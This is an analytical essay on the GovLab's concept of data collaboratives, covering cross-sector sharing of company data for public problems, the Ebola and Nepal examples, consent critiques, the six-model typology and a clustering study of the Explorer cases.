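# Data collaboratives: the GovLab's concept and research program

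## What a data collaborative is and why the GovLab argues for it

A data collaborative is a partnership in which organizations from different sectors share or reuse data to address a public problem. Typically a company holds the data, and a government agency, a charity or a university has a use for it. "Reuse" means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. For instance, phone companies keep call detail records, which show who connected to which mast and when, to run their networks. Researchers can use the same records to estimate where people went after an earthquake.

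The term in this sense comes from the Governance Lab (GovLab), a research group that Beth Simone Noveck and Stefaan Verhulst founded in 2012 to study how institutions can use data and technology to govern better. Sources differ on where the lab is based. *Leveraging Private Data for Public Good* (Verhulst, Young and colleagues, 2019) places it at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. Noveck now directs it from Northeastern University in Boston, where the Burnes Center for Social Change lists it as a partner project on its *Beth Simone Noveck* page. Verhulst's biography on the GovLab's *Team* page still places the lab at New York University, where he is a research professor. The lab seems to operate across both universities, with Noveck at Northeastern and Verhulst, the co-founder behind the work on data collaboratives, at NYU.

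### The 2015 essay and its example

Verhulst and his GovLab colleague David Sangokoya introduced the idea in *Data Collaboratives*, an essay of 22 April 2015 that opens with an example about Ebola. In July 2014 a sick passenger from Liberia brought the virus to Lagos, a city of 21 million. According to the essay, government agencies, universities and hospitals then worked with telecommunications companies and healthcare organizations to share data on patients and trace their contacts. Two months later Nigeria had contained the virus. The essay cites the call records from this example as a type of valuable data that is privately held.

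Nigeria's Ebola outbreak is a good opening but a shaky example of data reuse. In *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, the account by Nigeria's health ministry and its international partners, Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues (2014) credit an emergency operations center, which officials set up within three days of the passenger's arrival and staffed partly from the national polio program. Contact tracers followed 894 people and made about 18,500 face-to-face visits to check them for symptoms. The account doesn't mention call records. The tracers used telephones and mobile data platforms to send in answers they had just gathered on doorsteps, which is new collection, not reuse. The company data in the account consists of passenger manifests from two flights between Lagos and Port Harcourt, which responders used to contact people who had flown with a patient.

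Other accounts are consistent with a larger private role. Fawole, Dalhat and colleagues (2017), in *Contact tracing following outbreak of Ebola virus disease in urban settings*, say that electronic technology, among other things, helped the tracers, and *An account of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* describes "massive support" from the private sector and the international community. Phone companies may well have handed over call records too. But Shuaib and colleagues explain the containment without those records, so the founding example is much better evidence for cooperation between sectors than for the reuse of call records.

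Practitioners already had names for this sort of arrangement, including "data philanthropy" and "corporate data sharing". Verhulst and Sangokoya had used the latter in an essay that Britto, Sangokoya and colleagues include in a GovLab reading list. In the 2017 conference paper *Data Collaboratives as a New Frontier of Cross-Sector Partnerships*, Susha, Janssen and Verhulst chose "data collaborative" over "data philanthropy" because it emphasizes the parties working together, while the older terms suggest that one of them is giving something away.

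They also found that the phrase was older than the GovLab's use of it. Researchers had described MetroGIS, a Minnesota initiative for sharing geographic data that dates to 1996, as a data collaborative, and American projects in perinatal care and education had used the phrase in their names. Verhulst and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the GovLab "coined" the term in 2015, but it would be more accurate to say that the lab gave a loose, existing label a general meaning.

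In the abstract of a 2026 paper, *Orchestrating and Designing Data Collaboratives*, Verhulst writes that he introduced the concept in 2017, but it had already appeared in the 2015 essay. He may have been thinking of the 2017 paper with Susha and Janssen, or of datacollaboratives.org, the website on the subject that the GovLab launched that year.

### What counts as one

The definitions differ in ways that change which projects qualify. The GovLab's blog copy of the 2015 essay defines a data collaborative as "a new form of public-private partnership" whose participants come from different sectors and exchange data to help solve public problems. *An Introduction to Data Collaboratives*, a later slide introduction by Verhulst, Young and Srinivasan, quotes the same passage, with the same date, as "a new form of collaboration, beyond the public-private partnership model". A few slides later, it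 calls data collaboratives a new form of public-private partnership. The lab apparently did not consider the difference important, but it affects which projects count. A public-private partnership needs a public body, so a deal between a phone company and a charity, with no government involved, fits only the wider phrase.

Bartolomucci and Bresolin (2025), in *Understanding data collaboratives ten years after their definition*, attribute to the 2015 essay a wording that matches neither GovLab version. Their wording describes data collaboratives as "new organisational forms" in which agencies, nonprofits and firms share specific datasets to address an important societal problem.

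A bigger disagreement concerns who must hold the data. In 2017, Susha and colleagues, including Verhulst, defined data collaboratives as cross-sector initiatives "aimed at data collection, sharing, or processing" to address a societal challenge. They were most interested in company data but stated that both businesses and governments could share data. By 2019, Verhulst and colleagues required the data to come from a private-sector entity and be used with a partner from government, civil society or academia for public good. If a health ministry gives hospital statistics to a university and a medical charity, that is a data collaborative under the 2017 definition but not the 2019 one. The same is true of a project in which a city and a company gather new data together, because the later definition requires data the company already has.

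The narrower definition suits the GovLab's argument better because that argument is about data that companies hold, but the wider one is closer to how people use the term.

### Open data, clubs and markets

Open data is data that anyone may access and reuse for any purpose. Bartolomucci and Bresolin use concepts from economics to explain how a data collaborative differs from open data. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and excludable if the holder can keep people out. Data is non-rivalrous. Open data advocates also treat it as non-excludable, and so as a public good, like street lighting. Bartolomucci and Bresolin argue that the partners in a data collaborative treat data as a club good, which is non-rivalrous but available only to approved members, and use it toward a goal they have set beforehand.

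A data ecosystem is a looser network than a data collaborative, and its organizations exchange data for their own reasons. Data in an ecosystem is a market good, and supply and demand determine who gets it. Members may compete with one another and need not share a goal. Bartolomucci and Bresolin hold that members of a collaborative must not compete over the analysis they do with the shared data, and that the social mission fails unless they work toward the same goal.

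This is the clearest account of the concept available, but it does not describe the GovLab's own practice very well. One of the six practice areas in the lab's 2019 typology, public interfaces, covers data that companies open to outsiders with few restrictions. The slide introduction includes revenue as a motive for sharing and gives the example of Telefónica, which sells aggregated phone data. Verhulst (2023), in *Data Collaboratives*, places the idea within the history of open data. Verhulst describes a first wave of freedom-of-information laws, which let journalists and activists request government data, and a second in which governments published data by default. The third, now under way, starts from what users need and relies on partnerships between sectors to supply it.

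Bartolomucci and Bresolin are therefore proposing a stricter use of the term, which would exclude some of the GovLab's cases. Their rule does isolate the idea that makes the concept interesting, which is that a company may let a few outsiders see, on agreed terms, data it would never publish.

### The argument for data collaboratives

The GovLab's case starts from the claim that companies hold much of the data that matters for public problems. In 2015 Verhulst and Sangokoya listed click histories, online purchases, sensor data and call records as examples. In 2019 Verhulst and colleagues gave nearly the same list, with social media added, and described it as much of the "most useful, timely and comprehensive" data there is. Companies do hold this data, but it is less clear whether it is what policymakers most need. Susha and colleagues cite a study of European data-for-policy projects in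 which public datasets were still the main source. The GovLab would take that as a sign of how much company data is going to waste, but it could equally mean that officials can do most of their work with data governments already have.

The next premise is that the supply of data is not matched to the demand for it. Data and the people who could use it are scattered across government, companies and civil society, and those who hold a useful dataset often do not know who needs it. Verhulst and colleagues think most commentators worry about the misuse of data and overlook "a persistent failure to re-use data responsibly for public good". Their argument has some merit, because if using data does not use it up, leaving a dataset idle when it could have helped looks like pure waste.

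However, companies can lose something by sharing data. Verhulst wrote in 2023 that data stays in silos because of regulatory caution, general distrust and the search for competitive advantage, and a competitive advantage is worth money to the company that has it. Verhulst and colleagues describe "tremendous inefficiencies and lost potential" but don't estimate the loss when they set out the argument, so readers cannot weigh it against what companies would give up.

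Verhulst believes the problem is getting worse. *The Case for Strategic Data Stewardship* (Verhulst, 2026) describes a "data winter" in which fear of misuse, uncertain regulation and the race to train AI systems have concentrated access to data among a few actors and made collaboration more expensive. *Reimagining Data Governance in the Age of AI*, by Zahuranec, Singh and colleagues, draws on the lab's work in 2025 and reports that demand for data was growing fast while open data initiatives slowed.

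Partnerships are meant to remedy this. A company can limit access to partners it trusts. The partners bring knowledge of the problem, and sometimes analysts, and can combine the company's data with their own. In an OECD chapter, *Reusing data responsibly to achieve development goals*, Verhulst (2021) adds that reusing data is cheap because someone has already paid to collect it. These benefits depend on the partners designing the arrangement responsibly, and most of the disagreement is about that condition.

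As for what the public gets, Verhulst, Young and Srinivasan distinguish five kinds of value:

- Situational awareness and response. After the Nepal earthquake of April 2015 the mobile operator Ncell gave anonymized phone data to Flowminder, a Swedish nonprofit, which mapped where people had gone and passed the maps to the government and UN agencies.
- Public service design and delivery. The mapping company Esri and the navigation app Waze supply traffic reports from drivers to governments planning transport.
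- Knowledge creation and transfer. US health agencies, ten biopharmaceutical companies and several nonprofits pool data in the search for new diagnostics and therapies.
- Prediction and forecasting. Intel and researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, use satellite images to predict drought.
- Impact assessment and evaluation. The market research company Nielsen and the World Food Program monitor food insecurity through mobile phone surveys, which helps the program decide where to send resources.

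Some of the examples fit their categories poorly. Deciding where to send food is different from evaluating whether food aid worked, and a survey run to measure hunger is not reuse. In 2023 Verhulst gave a better example, the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel Initiative, which monitors medical products already on the market for adverse reactions. It runs its analyses on the local databases of private health organizations, so partners can learn from the data without anyone handing over a copy. Verhulst's 2023 paper lists four kinds of value. It drops service design as a heading and adds "understanding cause and effect", for which the example is again the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

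The examples also don't establish how much good they did. Verhulst, Young and Srinivasan write that the Nepal project saved "hundreds if not thousands of lives" but give no source. The maps were plausibly useful, but estimating how many lives they saved would require a comparison with how relief would have gone without them.

### Consent and power

Verhulst and colleagues stated in 2019 that the GovLab's work assumes the original data collection was "legitimate and ethical". That assumption is a fair way to keep a typology manageable, but it leaves out the harder part of an argument for reuse. Reuse by definition departs from the purpose of collection, so even entirely ethical collection cannot show that the reuse is acceptable. Someone who lets a phone company log her calls so that her phone works has not agreed to let a foreign research team study her movements. The GovLab acknowledges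 this problem in its slide introduction, where the listed risks include uses that conflict with the original purpose or consent, and the re-identification of individuals in data that was meant to be anonymous.

The sharpest version of the objection comes from an Ebola response. The Washington think tank Brookings (2016) published the optimistic case that researchers can reconstruct a whole country's movements from call records once an operator has removed names and numbers, and that with "appropriate restraint" such data could be of immediate use against Ebola. Sean McDonald's *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster*, a 2016 paper for the Centre for Internet and Society in India, examined the use of call records during the epidemic in Liberia. It objects that humanitarians and data scientists proposed to track migration and trace contacts through phone records without the users' consent. According to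 the paper, they also moved identifiable data across borders with little discussion of privacy or property law, and took the public benefit for granted. In a passage reproduced on the website Responsible Data, the paper says that disaster "often creates an implied social license for experimentation", on the assumption that new methods will bring better outcomes.

That assumption fared badly in neighboring Sierra Leone. *Cell Phones ≠ Self and Other Problems with Big Data*, an anthropological study of the country, examines the hope that call records from millions of phones would help stop Ebola by tracking contagious people. It concludes, "It did not work," and adds that such experiments can delay more urgent work during an epidemic. Part of the problem is that Ebola spreads through direct contact with body fluids, while a single phone mast can cover an entire neighborhood. Call records can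 therefore show thousands of people leaving a district but reveal very little about who touched whom. The Nepal maps needed only the first kind of information, but the 2015 essay conflated the two by putting call records in a story about contact tracing.

This weakens a reply the GovLab could otherwise make. Verhulst argued in 2023 that responsible practice has to count the risks of *not* using data as well as those of using it. The argument sounds compelling in an epidemic, but it holds only if using the data would have saved lives. If the method fails, using the data reduces people's privacy and wastes responders' time.

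Authorities can also use the law to obtain data without consent. During a later cluster of cases in Monrovia in November 2015, some contacts refused monitoring and others would not reveal where they were. According to *Ebola virus disease contact tracing activities, lessons learned and best practices*, Liberia's health ministry subpoenaed the phone companies, used the records to find where the missing people had been calling and texting, and searched those communities house by house. This was not a collaborative, and it overrode individuals far more directly than an anonymized mobility map does. But it had a legal instrument behind it and a named public authority that people could hold to account, which McDonald finds missing from more cooperative arrangements.

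Verhulst (2023) also argues from power, centering his case on the unequal distribution of data, including between citizens and the companies and governments that hold data about them. He argues that sharing flattens such hierarchies, and it clearly can between a company and a government. But when a phone company gives its records to a ministry, two powerful organizations know the subscriber's movements instead of one, and she has no more access or control than before. To help her, the arrangement would have to give her some say in it.

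The GovLab responds to worries about trust mainly with procedures. *Sharing private data for the public good*, an essay for The New Economy, argues that these worries are legitimate and that rigorous frameworks are the best way to address them. The slide introduction sets out a four-part framework for "data responsibility". Partners should define the need before they work with the data, and never use data simply because they can. They should check that they have the skills the method requires. Before the work starts, they should identify the risks to individuals and communities, especially vulnerable ones, and plan how to manage them. They should also follow applicable legal and ethical standards.

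Applying the first two parts of the framework honestly might have stopped the attempt to track contagious people in Sierra Leone. The framework is weaker on consent because it gives the subjects of the data no role in any of its four parts and leaves the data user to work out which legal and ethical standards apply. In McDonald's account, the data user is the wrong party to trust with that decision. According to the abstract in the GovLab's own research catalog, McDonald faults humanitarian organizations for "underestimating the practical and legal implications" of the systems they promote.

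A social license goes further toward meeting the objection. It means that the people and communities affected by a data use accept it, in addition to the law permitting it. Verhulst made establishing one for reuse part of his 2023 program, and the GovLab's staff now run projects on it. McDonald uses nearly the same term in the opposite sense, for a license that responders infer from the urgency of a disaster when nobody affected has granted anything. A real social license would require somebody to ask the people affected, preferably before the emergency, and to accept a refusal. A phone company cannot easily ask millions of subscribers one at a time, so some group would have to answer on their behalf. If the company or the ministry picks that group, the people in the records are not much better off.

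## The six models and how well they divide the field

In October 2019 Verhulst and colleagues sorted data collaboratives into six models, which they called practice areas. They had collected more than 150 cases, and they thought most writing on the subject discussed how companies should share data and ignored how companies were already doing it. They therefore meant the typology to describe current practice, though they also hoped it would speed up the creation of new collaboratives.

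### The grid

The typology uses two variables, engagement and accessibility. Engagement is how much the company that holds the data and the data user design the use together. In independent use, the company has little direct involvement in what others do with its data. In cooperative use, the two sides choose the focus together. In directed use, the company picks the purpose and looks for partners to pursue it. Accessibility is open if the company places very few restrictions on who gets the data, and restricted if only partners chosen in advance get it.

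| | Restricted access | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent use** | Trusted intermediary | Public interfaces |
| **Cooperative use** | Research and analysis partnerships | Data pooling |
| **Directed use** | Intelligence generation | Prizes and challenges |

In a public interface, one company gives outsiders access to processed data or to a tool such as a map. Users decide how to use it, within any conditions the company sets. Some companies offer an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software request data automatically. Others build a data platform, which is a website or app that takes less technical skill to use. Uber Movement was a platform that gave city planners average speeds and traffic patterns drawn from more than two billion Uber trips.

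A trusted intermediary stands between the company and the user, who generally don't deal with each other directly. In data brokerage, the intermediary matches the two and controls access to the data. For example, holders of clinical data agree on terms with the Yale University Open Data Access project, which then grants or refuses researchers' requests. In third-party analytics, the intermediary analyzes the data and passes on only the findings. Sometimes the analyst sends an algorithm to the company's servers, so the data never leaves them. Verhulst and colleagues found this setup common in projects that use call detail records.

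In data pooling, several data holders, including companies, combine their datasets into one collection. Anyone can use a public pool, but only approved partners can use a private one. The holders decide what goes in, and they may or may not have a say in how others use it. The Humanitarian Data Exchange, a mostly public pool run by a United Nations office, held more than 9,800 datasets from 1,200 sources in 2019.

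Research and analysis partnerships are the most common model in the GovLab's collection. A company shares specific proprietary data with a specific partner, and the two agree on how the partner will use it. The partnership can be a data transfer, as when Dutch supermarket chains supply the scanner data that Statistics Netherlands uses in its consumer price index. It can also be a data fellowship, in which a researcher joins the company for a fixed period or the company's analysts go to work inside a charity.

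In prizes and challenges, the organizers set a problem and contestants get data to work on it. In an open innovation challenge, anyone who enters gets the data. In a selective one, contestants first submit a proposal, which lets the company share more sensitive material. Türk Telekom offered research groups anonymized call detail records so they could look for ways to improve life for the more than 3.5 million Syrian refugees in Turkey. Each proposal had to address safety and security, integration, education, unemployment or health, and a panel of experts judged them before anyone received the records.

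Intelligence generation has no sub-types. The company chooses the question, analyzes its own data and publishes only the findings. The JPMorgan Chase Institute does this with the bank's data, in reports on subjects such as how families manage their tax refunds. Verhulst and colleagues note that these outputs generally don't allow for peer review.

### The Nepal earthquake in more detail

Verhulst and colleagues accept that engagement and access alone miss a lot, so they add ten more variables to make a checklist of twelve, in four groups. They also print a blank profile with room for nine of the twelve, but don't fill it in for any case.

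In Nepal, Flowminder turned Ncell's phone records into maps for the government and UN agencies. Verhulst and colleagues class this project as third-party analytics, and it is a good case for testing the six models. The answers below are inferred from this outline of the project.

| Group | Variable | Choices | Nepal, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data accessibility | Access | Open or restricted | Restricted |
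| | Availability | On-site at the company, or online | Depends on where Flowminder ran the analysis |
| Data attributes | Temporality | On demand (historic data) or ongoing | Probably both |
| | Type of data | Pre-processed data or insights | Data to Flowminder, insights to the agencies |
| | Providers | Single or multiple | Single |
| | Variety | One dataset or several | Apparently one |
| Collaboration dynamics | Engagement | Independent, cooperative or directed | Independent on the grid, but arguably cooperative |
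| | Flow | One direction or several | One direction |
| | Relationship | Bilateral, multilateral or distributed | Multilateral |
| | Sectors | Private, public, civil | All three |
| Scope | Focus | Purpose-bound or flexible | Purpose-bound |
| | Timeframe | Time-bound or open-ended | Probably time-bound |

Half of the rows are easy. The type of data is one of the difficult ones, because the project had two handovers and the profile has room for only one answer. The privacy of Ncell's customers depended mostly on the first handover, which let somebody outside the company work with their records, while the project's value to relief workers depended on the second.

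Temporality has a similar problem. A displacement map needs recent records to show where people are and older ones to show where they would normally be, so "on demand" and "ongoing" aren't mutually exclusive here.

Engagement fits the Ncell case least well. The grid places every trusted intermediary under independent use, meaning the company has little involvement in the reuse. But a phone company that hands sensitive records to one analyst for one emergency has presumably agreed to the purpose. "Independent" better describes the relief agencies, which could use the maps without negotiating with Ncell.

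A project in Bangladesh shows how much the label can depend on which features are emphasized. Researchers used anonymized call detail records from the operator Grameenphone to study how people moved before and after Cyclone Mahasen, which affected 1.3 million people in May 2013. Verhulst and colleagues classify the project as a private data pool because it combined the phone records with other data and involved ministries, telecommunications companies and disaster researchers. On the checklist, it would closely resemble the Nepal project, with restricted access, a single phone company and a defined purpose. Someone planning a similar project would learn more from the twelve checklist answers than from the model's name.

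### Cases at the edges

Web scraping means copying data from a website for analysis elsewhere. Verhulst and colleagues exclude it because the data holder takes no action to make the data available. One of their examples of scraping is a 2017 study that used photo tags from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, to improve flood prediction. Excluding scraping is correct under a definition that requires partnership.

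They don't apply the rule consistently, though. Their discussion of scraping includes a project in which Pulse Lab Jakarta worked with two Indonesian ministries, UNICEF and the World Health Organization to analyze public tweets about vaccines, but the appendix lists the same project as a data collaborative. This may be a slip, but the project did involve plenty of collaboration across organizations, with only Twitter absent.

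The exclusion also depends on a rather minor distinction. Researchers at the University of Utah tracked discussions of Ebola, influenza, electronic cigarettes and marijuana on Reddit, and their work does count because they used Reddit's public API. Reddit seems to have been no more involved in that research than Flickr was in the flood study, except that it had agreed in advance to let people take the data. That agreement matters to the company but makes little difference to the people who wrote the posts.

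Intelligence generation has the opposite gap, because the company has no partner. The 2019 definition requires someone from another sector to be involved in using the data, so a bank that studies its own customers and publishes a report doesn't meet it. Verhulst and colleagues concede that the model involves no direct sharing between sectors, but they include it because it shows the public value of private data and because outsiders could help choose the questions or act on the answers.

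The first reason is too broad, since they say the same about scraping. The second is better and would make a sensible test. Work would count if an outside body helped to set the question. Many corporate research reports would probably fail this test because they involve no collaboration, though they may still be good research.

Data pooling is in the grid's cell for open access and cooperative use, but neither of its sub-types fits there. Verhulst and colleagues describe public pools as open and suited to independent uses, which would put them with public interfaces. Private pools are restricted and usually cooperative, like research partnerships. Verhulst and colleagues keep pooling in the open column by counting data as open when all the contributing partners can see it, even though they define restricted access as access for pre-selected partners only. One could reasonably argue that public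 pools are cooperative because the partners build them together, even if others then use them independently, but this changes the meaning of engagement from designing the use to designing the dataset.

Challenges also fall into more than one column. A selective challenge is restricted and directed, so it shares a cell with intelligence generation, which it hardly resembles. LinkedIn's Economic Graph Challenge is listed as open, even though entrants had to propose a use of the data and LinkedIn picked the winners. Waze's program for cities is listed as a public interface, but it runs on an account-protected platform for governments and nonprofits. A Google.org fellowship, listed as a research partnership, sends Google's engineers and data scientists to work in a charity, and their work need not involve any Google data.

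### The overlap objection

Bartolomucci and Bresolin argue that the six categories can overlap because they are based on only two variables. They add that the categories mix criteria, since some describe how an intermediary works and others describe how partners collect data. They also object that the typology includes open data projects and the work of single organizations, which they regard as separate fields.

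The six models overlap because their names refer to things other than the grid's two variables. "Trusted intermediary" refers to who stands in the middle, "data pooling" to how many holders contribute, and "prizes and challenges" to how users come forward. One project can easily have all three features. DrivenData, for instance, is a third party that hosts competitions with data from an energy company, a US government agency and a heart disease database. The number of variables doesn't cause the overlap. A grid with three rows and two columns has six cells, and if each case gets one value on each variable, no case can land in two of them.

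Verhulst and colleagues partly answer this by saying that both variables "exist on a spectrum". That accounts for borderline cases such as Waze, whose platform is more restricted than a public download but less restricted than a private agreement. It doesn't help with DrivenData, because the project matches three descriptions at once and would still match them if somebody could measure its openness exactly.

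The names are also older than the grid. In 2015 Verhulst and Sangokoya listed six forms of data collaborative: research partnerships, prizes and challenges, trusted intermediaries, APIs, intelligence products and corporate data pooling. The 2019 list is nearly the same, with APIs broadened to public interfaces. The GovLab seems to have fitted the two variables to categories it already had, which would explain why some categories are so awkward to place on the grid.

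In their 2017 paper, Susha and colleagues, including Verhulst, the typology's lead author, wrote of the earlier list that "the forms overlap" and gave the example of a challenge that provides an API. They also said that the list was based on anecdotal examples and a mix of characteristics. Bartolomucci and Bresolin repeated this criticism eight years later.

The typology works well as a list of recognizable options for a company that has never shared data, which loses nothing if two of them can be combined. Verhulst and colleagues mostly present it this way, and they decline to rank the models. The typology is much weaker as a basis for statistics, because a case can fit several models, and the share of cases in each depends on which one the person sorting them preferred.

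### Sorting by dimension

The 2017 taxonomy by Susha and colleagues avoids the overlap by describing a collaborative along fourteen separate dimensions instead of assigning it to a category. Six dimensions cover the sharing of data and eight cover its use. The sharing dimensions are the type and content of the data, whether it relates to a specific place, how many companies provide it, how many industries they come from, whether an intermediary is involved, and the degree of access. The use dimensions include who the users are, how the provider selects them, whether there is a specified problem, what incentive users have, how long the sharing continues, whether users work together, and what results.

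DrivenData fits easily into a scheme like this. Its competitions have an intermediary, several providers, sharing tied to an event and, where there is a prize, a tangible incentive, and none of these features excludes another.

Susha and colleagues followed a published method for building taxonomies in information systems research. The method starts with one characteristic that every dimension must relate to, and they chose the relationship between the supply of data and the demand for it. They then took five cases from a GovLab directory, one each from health, economic development, education, environment and infrastructure, and wrote short summaries from the projects' official web pages. They used five more cases to check whether the dimensions were sufficient. This produced ten dimensions, and a literature search added two more, which cover whether users collaborate with one another and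 what an intermediary does. They showed the result to eight open data researchers at Delft University of Technology, then merged some of the characteristics and added the last two dimensions.

This procedure is more careful than any that Verhulst and colleagues describe for the 2019 grid, but it draws on few cases. The directory held only 23 at the time, and ten of them shaped the taxonomy. Official web pages are also a poor source of information about incentives and about who really chose the problem. Susha and colleagues meant the taxonomy to help companies, policymakers and researchers find a suitable form of collaboration, but only researchers took part in the evaluation.

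The taxonomy's detail also makes it harder to use. Even if each of the fourteen dimensions had only two possible values, there would be 16,384 combinations, and the taxonomy doesn't indicate which of them work. Few managers would choose from a list that long, but they can act on a suggestion like "run a challenge."

The 2019 checklist should have kept one distinction from 2017. Under type of data, Susha and colleagues separate data that companies observe without people's explicit knowledge, such as the location of their phones, from data that people post themselves and data they volunteer. This distinction bears directly on consent, but none of the checklist's twelve variables records it. Someone could complete the profile for Nepal without mentioning Ncell's subscribers.

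### Sorting by problem

In 2019 Verhulst and colleagues deliberately left governance out. They mentioned data trusts, in which an independent steward looks after data for the benefit of a group, only to say that they were beyond the scope of the typology. Verhulst took up the subject in the 2026 paper on orchestrating and designing data collaboratives. The abstract names trusts and six other models:

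- data commons, which a community manages as a shared resource
- data cooperatives, which belong to their members
- data unions, through which people bargain collectively over their data
- data intermediaries
- data sandboxes, controlled settings for trying out a use
- data spaces, which give many organizations common rules for exchanging data

Verhulst argues that each of these models responds to a different coordination problem, and that people wrongly treat them as rivals. The abstract lists seven such problems: transaction costs, unequal power, too little legitimacy, the need to govern collectively, unequal ownership, uncertainty across the system and difficulty scaling up. It doesn't match them to the models one by one.

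Some of the matches are fairly easy to guess. An intermediary should reduce transaction costs, meaning the time and money it takes to find a partner and agree on terms. A sandbox suits uncertainty because the partners can test a use before committing to it, and a data space seems designed for scale. The other matches are harder to guess because a union, a cooperative or a commons could each plausibly address unequal power, unequal ownership or the need to govern collectively, and a trust might help with both power and legitimacy. If one model can treat several problems, a one-to-one scheme will also have overlaps. Verhulst does allow several arrangements to exist side by side, and gives data stewards, the people responsible for public-interest uses of an organization's data, the job of working out which is needed and when.

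The 2026 scheme is more ambitious than the other two because it is meant for diagnosis. The 2019 grid can be untidy, but it doesn't predict anything. Saying that a certain institution solves a certain problem is a causal claim, which researchers could test by comparing similar projects with and without that institution.

The 2026 terms also give a different reading of Nepal. The 2019 grid mainly shows that Flowminder was a third party with restricted access. As an intermediary, it probably did make it easier for Ncell and the relief agencies to work together, but that difficulty was only one of the problems. The records described the movements of people whom nobody had asked for permission. This is a legitimacy deficit, and an intermediary that answers to the phone company and the agencies does little to fix it.

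## What the Data Collaboratives Explorer contains and what it shows

The GovLab drew the cases for its 2019 typology from the Data Collaboratives Explorer, an online repository it opened in January 2017 as part of datacollaboratives.org. In its announcement, *Launching DataCollaboratives.org* (2017), the GovLab promised "dozens" of examples in areas such as health, crisis response and infrastructure. The lab's researchers look for cases, and anyone else can submit one for them to evaluate.

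The lab had 145 cases by November 2018, according to the GovLab's *The Emergence of Data Collaboratives…in Numbers* (2018), and just over 150 by September 2019. Bartolomucci and Bresolin counted 249 in November 2024, the latest figure available. At least 20 of the newer cases deal with COVID-19, so the pandemic explains some of the growth. The rest could mean that more companies were sharing data, or only that the lab kept looking for cases. The list can't show how common data collaboratives are, because nobody has counted the companies that refused a request or the deals that partners never announced.

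In 2019 Verhulst and colleagues classed 25% of the cases as research and analysis partnerships, 20% as trusted intermediaries, 20% as public interfaces, 15% as intelligence generation, 12% as data pooling, and 8% as prizes and challenges. These shares are approximate because the models overlap, but all six forms recur in practice, since even prizes and challenges had about a dozen cases.

The Explorer cannot be used to estimate how often data collaboratives succeed. The GovLab introduced its entries as "cases where public value was created by exchanging data". If a project had to create value to be included, the list omits the failures needed to calculate a success rate.

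The records are also uneven. The GovLab labels cases by type of collaboration, region and sector, but Bartolomucci and Bresolin had to drop several fields from their statistical analysis. "Region" could refer to the project's promoters, its beneficiaries or the owners of the data, and they found no formal method behind the sector labels. Some cases had no entry for the type of data.

### Five clusters

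Bartolomucci and Bresolin first cut the list down to cases that meet six criteria:

- The partners come from at least two sectors.
- They pursue a purpose of general interest.
- Data is the main source of the value they create.
- Only a limited number of approved partners share the data.
- The partners don't compete over it.
- They depend on one another to reach a shared goal.

Bartolomucci and Bresolin excluded open data projects, initiatives by a single organization, competitive data ecosystems, and projects with no website or documents online. They report excluding 77 of the 249 cases, which should leave 172, but they analyzed 171.

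Some cases that should have been excluded seem to have passed the filter. Intelligence generation, in which the company has no partner, accounts for a third of the cases in one of the final clusters. Only 85 of the 171 cases have a clear objective, even though the partners are supposed to have set a goal beforehand. About 17 have no private-sector participant, so they would not meet the GovLab's 2019 definition.

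Health accounts for 72 of the remaining cases, and every other field has fewer than 20. Most of the partnerships (106) involve two sectors, while 50 involve three and 15 involve all four.

Bartolomucci and Bresolin recorded 17 variables for each case from public documents and used nine to group the cases. These covered whether public bodies took part, whether civil society did, how far the reuse departed from the data's original purpose, how often data changed hands, whether the project had a clear objective, whether social benefit was its main aim, what area it meant to affect, its geographic reach and its GovLab model. They scored the similarity of each pair of cases with a measure called Goodall3, which gives more weight to shared rare values than to shared common ones. Hierarchical clustering then joined similar cases into progressively larger groups. The researchers settled on five groups,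 based partly on a statistical measure of fit and partly on their own reading of the cases.

| Cluster | Cases | Public bodies take part | Clear objective | Clear link with profitability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven innovation | 31 | 42% | 3% | 26% | Azavea, a mapping software company, gave its fellows access to Amazon's satellite data |
| Large-scale research | 40 | 35% | 15% | 23% | One Mind, a nonprofit, pools data from patients with brain illnesses and injuries |
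| Systemic responses | 45 | 82% | 58% | 29% | The fitness app Strava shares cycling and running records with city planners |
| Emergency response | 27 | 63% | 93% | 15% | Digicel Haiti shared phone data with researchers after the 2010 earthquake |
| International development | 28 | 14% | 96% | 14% | Microsoft and an Indian eye institute work to eliminate avoidable blindness |

Public involvement differs most between systemic responses, many of which help run cities, and international development. Foreign companies, charities and universities tend to lead the development projects, often on grants, and Bartolomucci and Bresolin reasonably doubt that this work can scale up without local authorities. However, public involvement was one of the nine variables they used to form the clusters, so the method tends to separate cases that have it from cases that don't. The GovLab's model was another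 of the nine, so the overlaps they criticize in the 2019 typology also affect their own scheme.

About 22% of all cases have a clear link with profitability, but the meaning of that figure is unclear because the paper defines profitability in more than one way. One definition is whether the project could be profitable for the organization sharing the data, apart from any benefit to its image. Another is whether the collaborative can sustain itself. A phone company might well profit from a project that has no income of its own. In the systemic-response cluster, 29% of cases have a clear link with profitability, which is low under either definition, since nearly all of those projects are supposed to keep running.

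Among the cases that record the type of data, about half used personal data gathered by observation. The figure was 68% in both the emergency and the development clusters. The consent problem that McDonald raised over Ebola therefore extends beyond a few notorious cases.

Bartolomucci and Bresolin write that their clusters illustrate the domains in which data collaboratives "have been most effective". Their data can't support that claim, because the impact variable records the area a project is meant to affect, and none of the 17 variables measures whether it did. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that relying on secondary sources may have made the analysis less accurate, and they defend dropping poorly documented projects as a way to keep errors out. Dropping them probably did reduce errors, but it also tilted the sample toward projects whose websites were still maintained.

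### Which ones last

The clustering left out eight variables, including status (whether a project was ongoing, had concluded or had failed). The paper's stated reason is that status added no valuable information to the analysis. Most readers would have found it the most interesting number in the paper. The dataset was published, so others could count how many projects had each status.

Some well-known entries have not lasted in their original form. *Introducing Uber Movement* (Gilbertson and Salzberg, 2017) announced Uber's platform in the same month that the Explorer opened. By February 2021 the platform covered 51 cities, but Uber has since closed it. Reddit, whose public API supported the University of Utah's health research, began charging heavy users for access in 2023. A weakness of public interfaces like these is that users have no negotiated agreement with the company, so it can withdraw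 the data or change the terms at any time.

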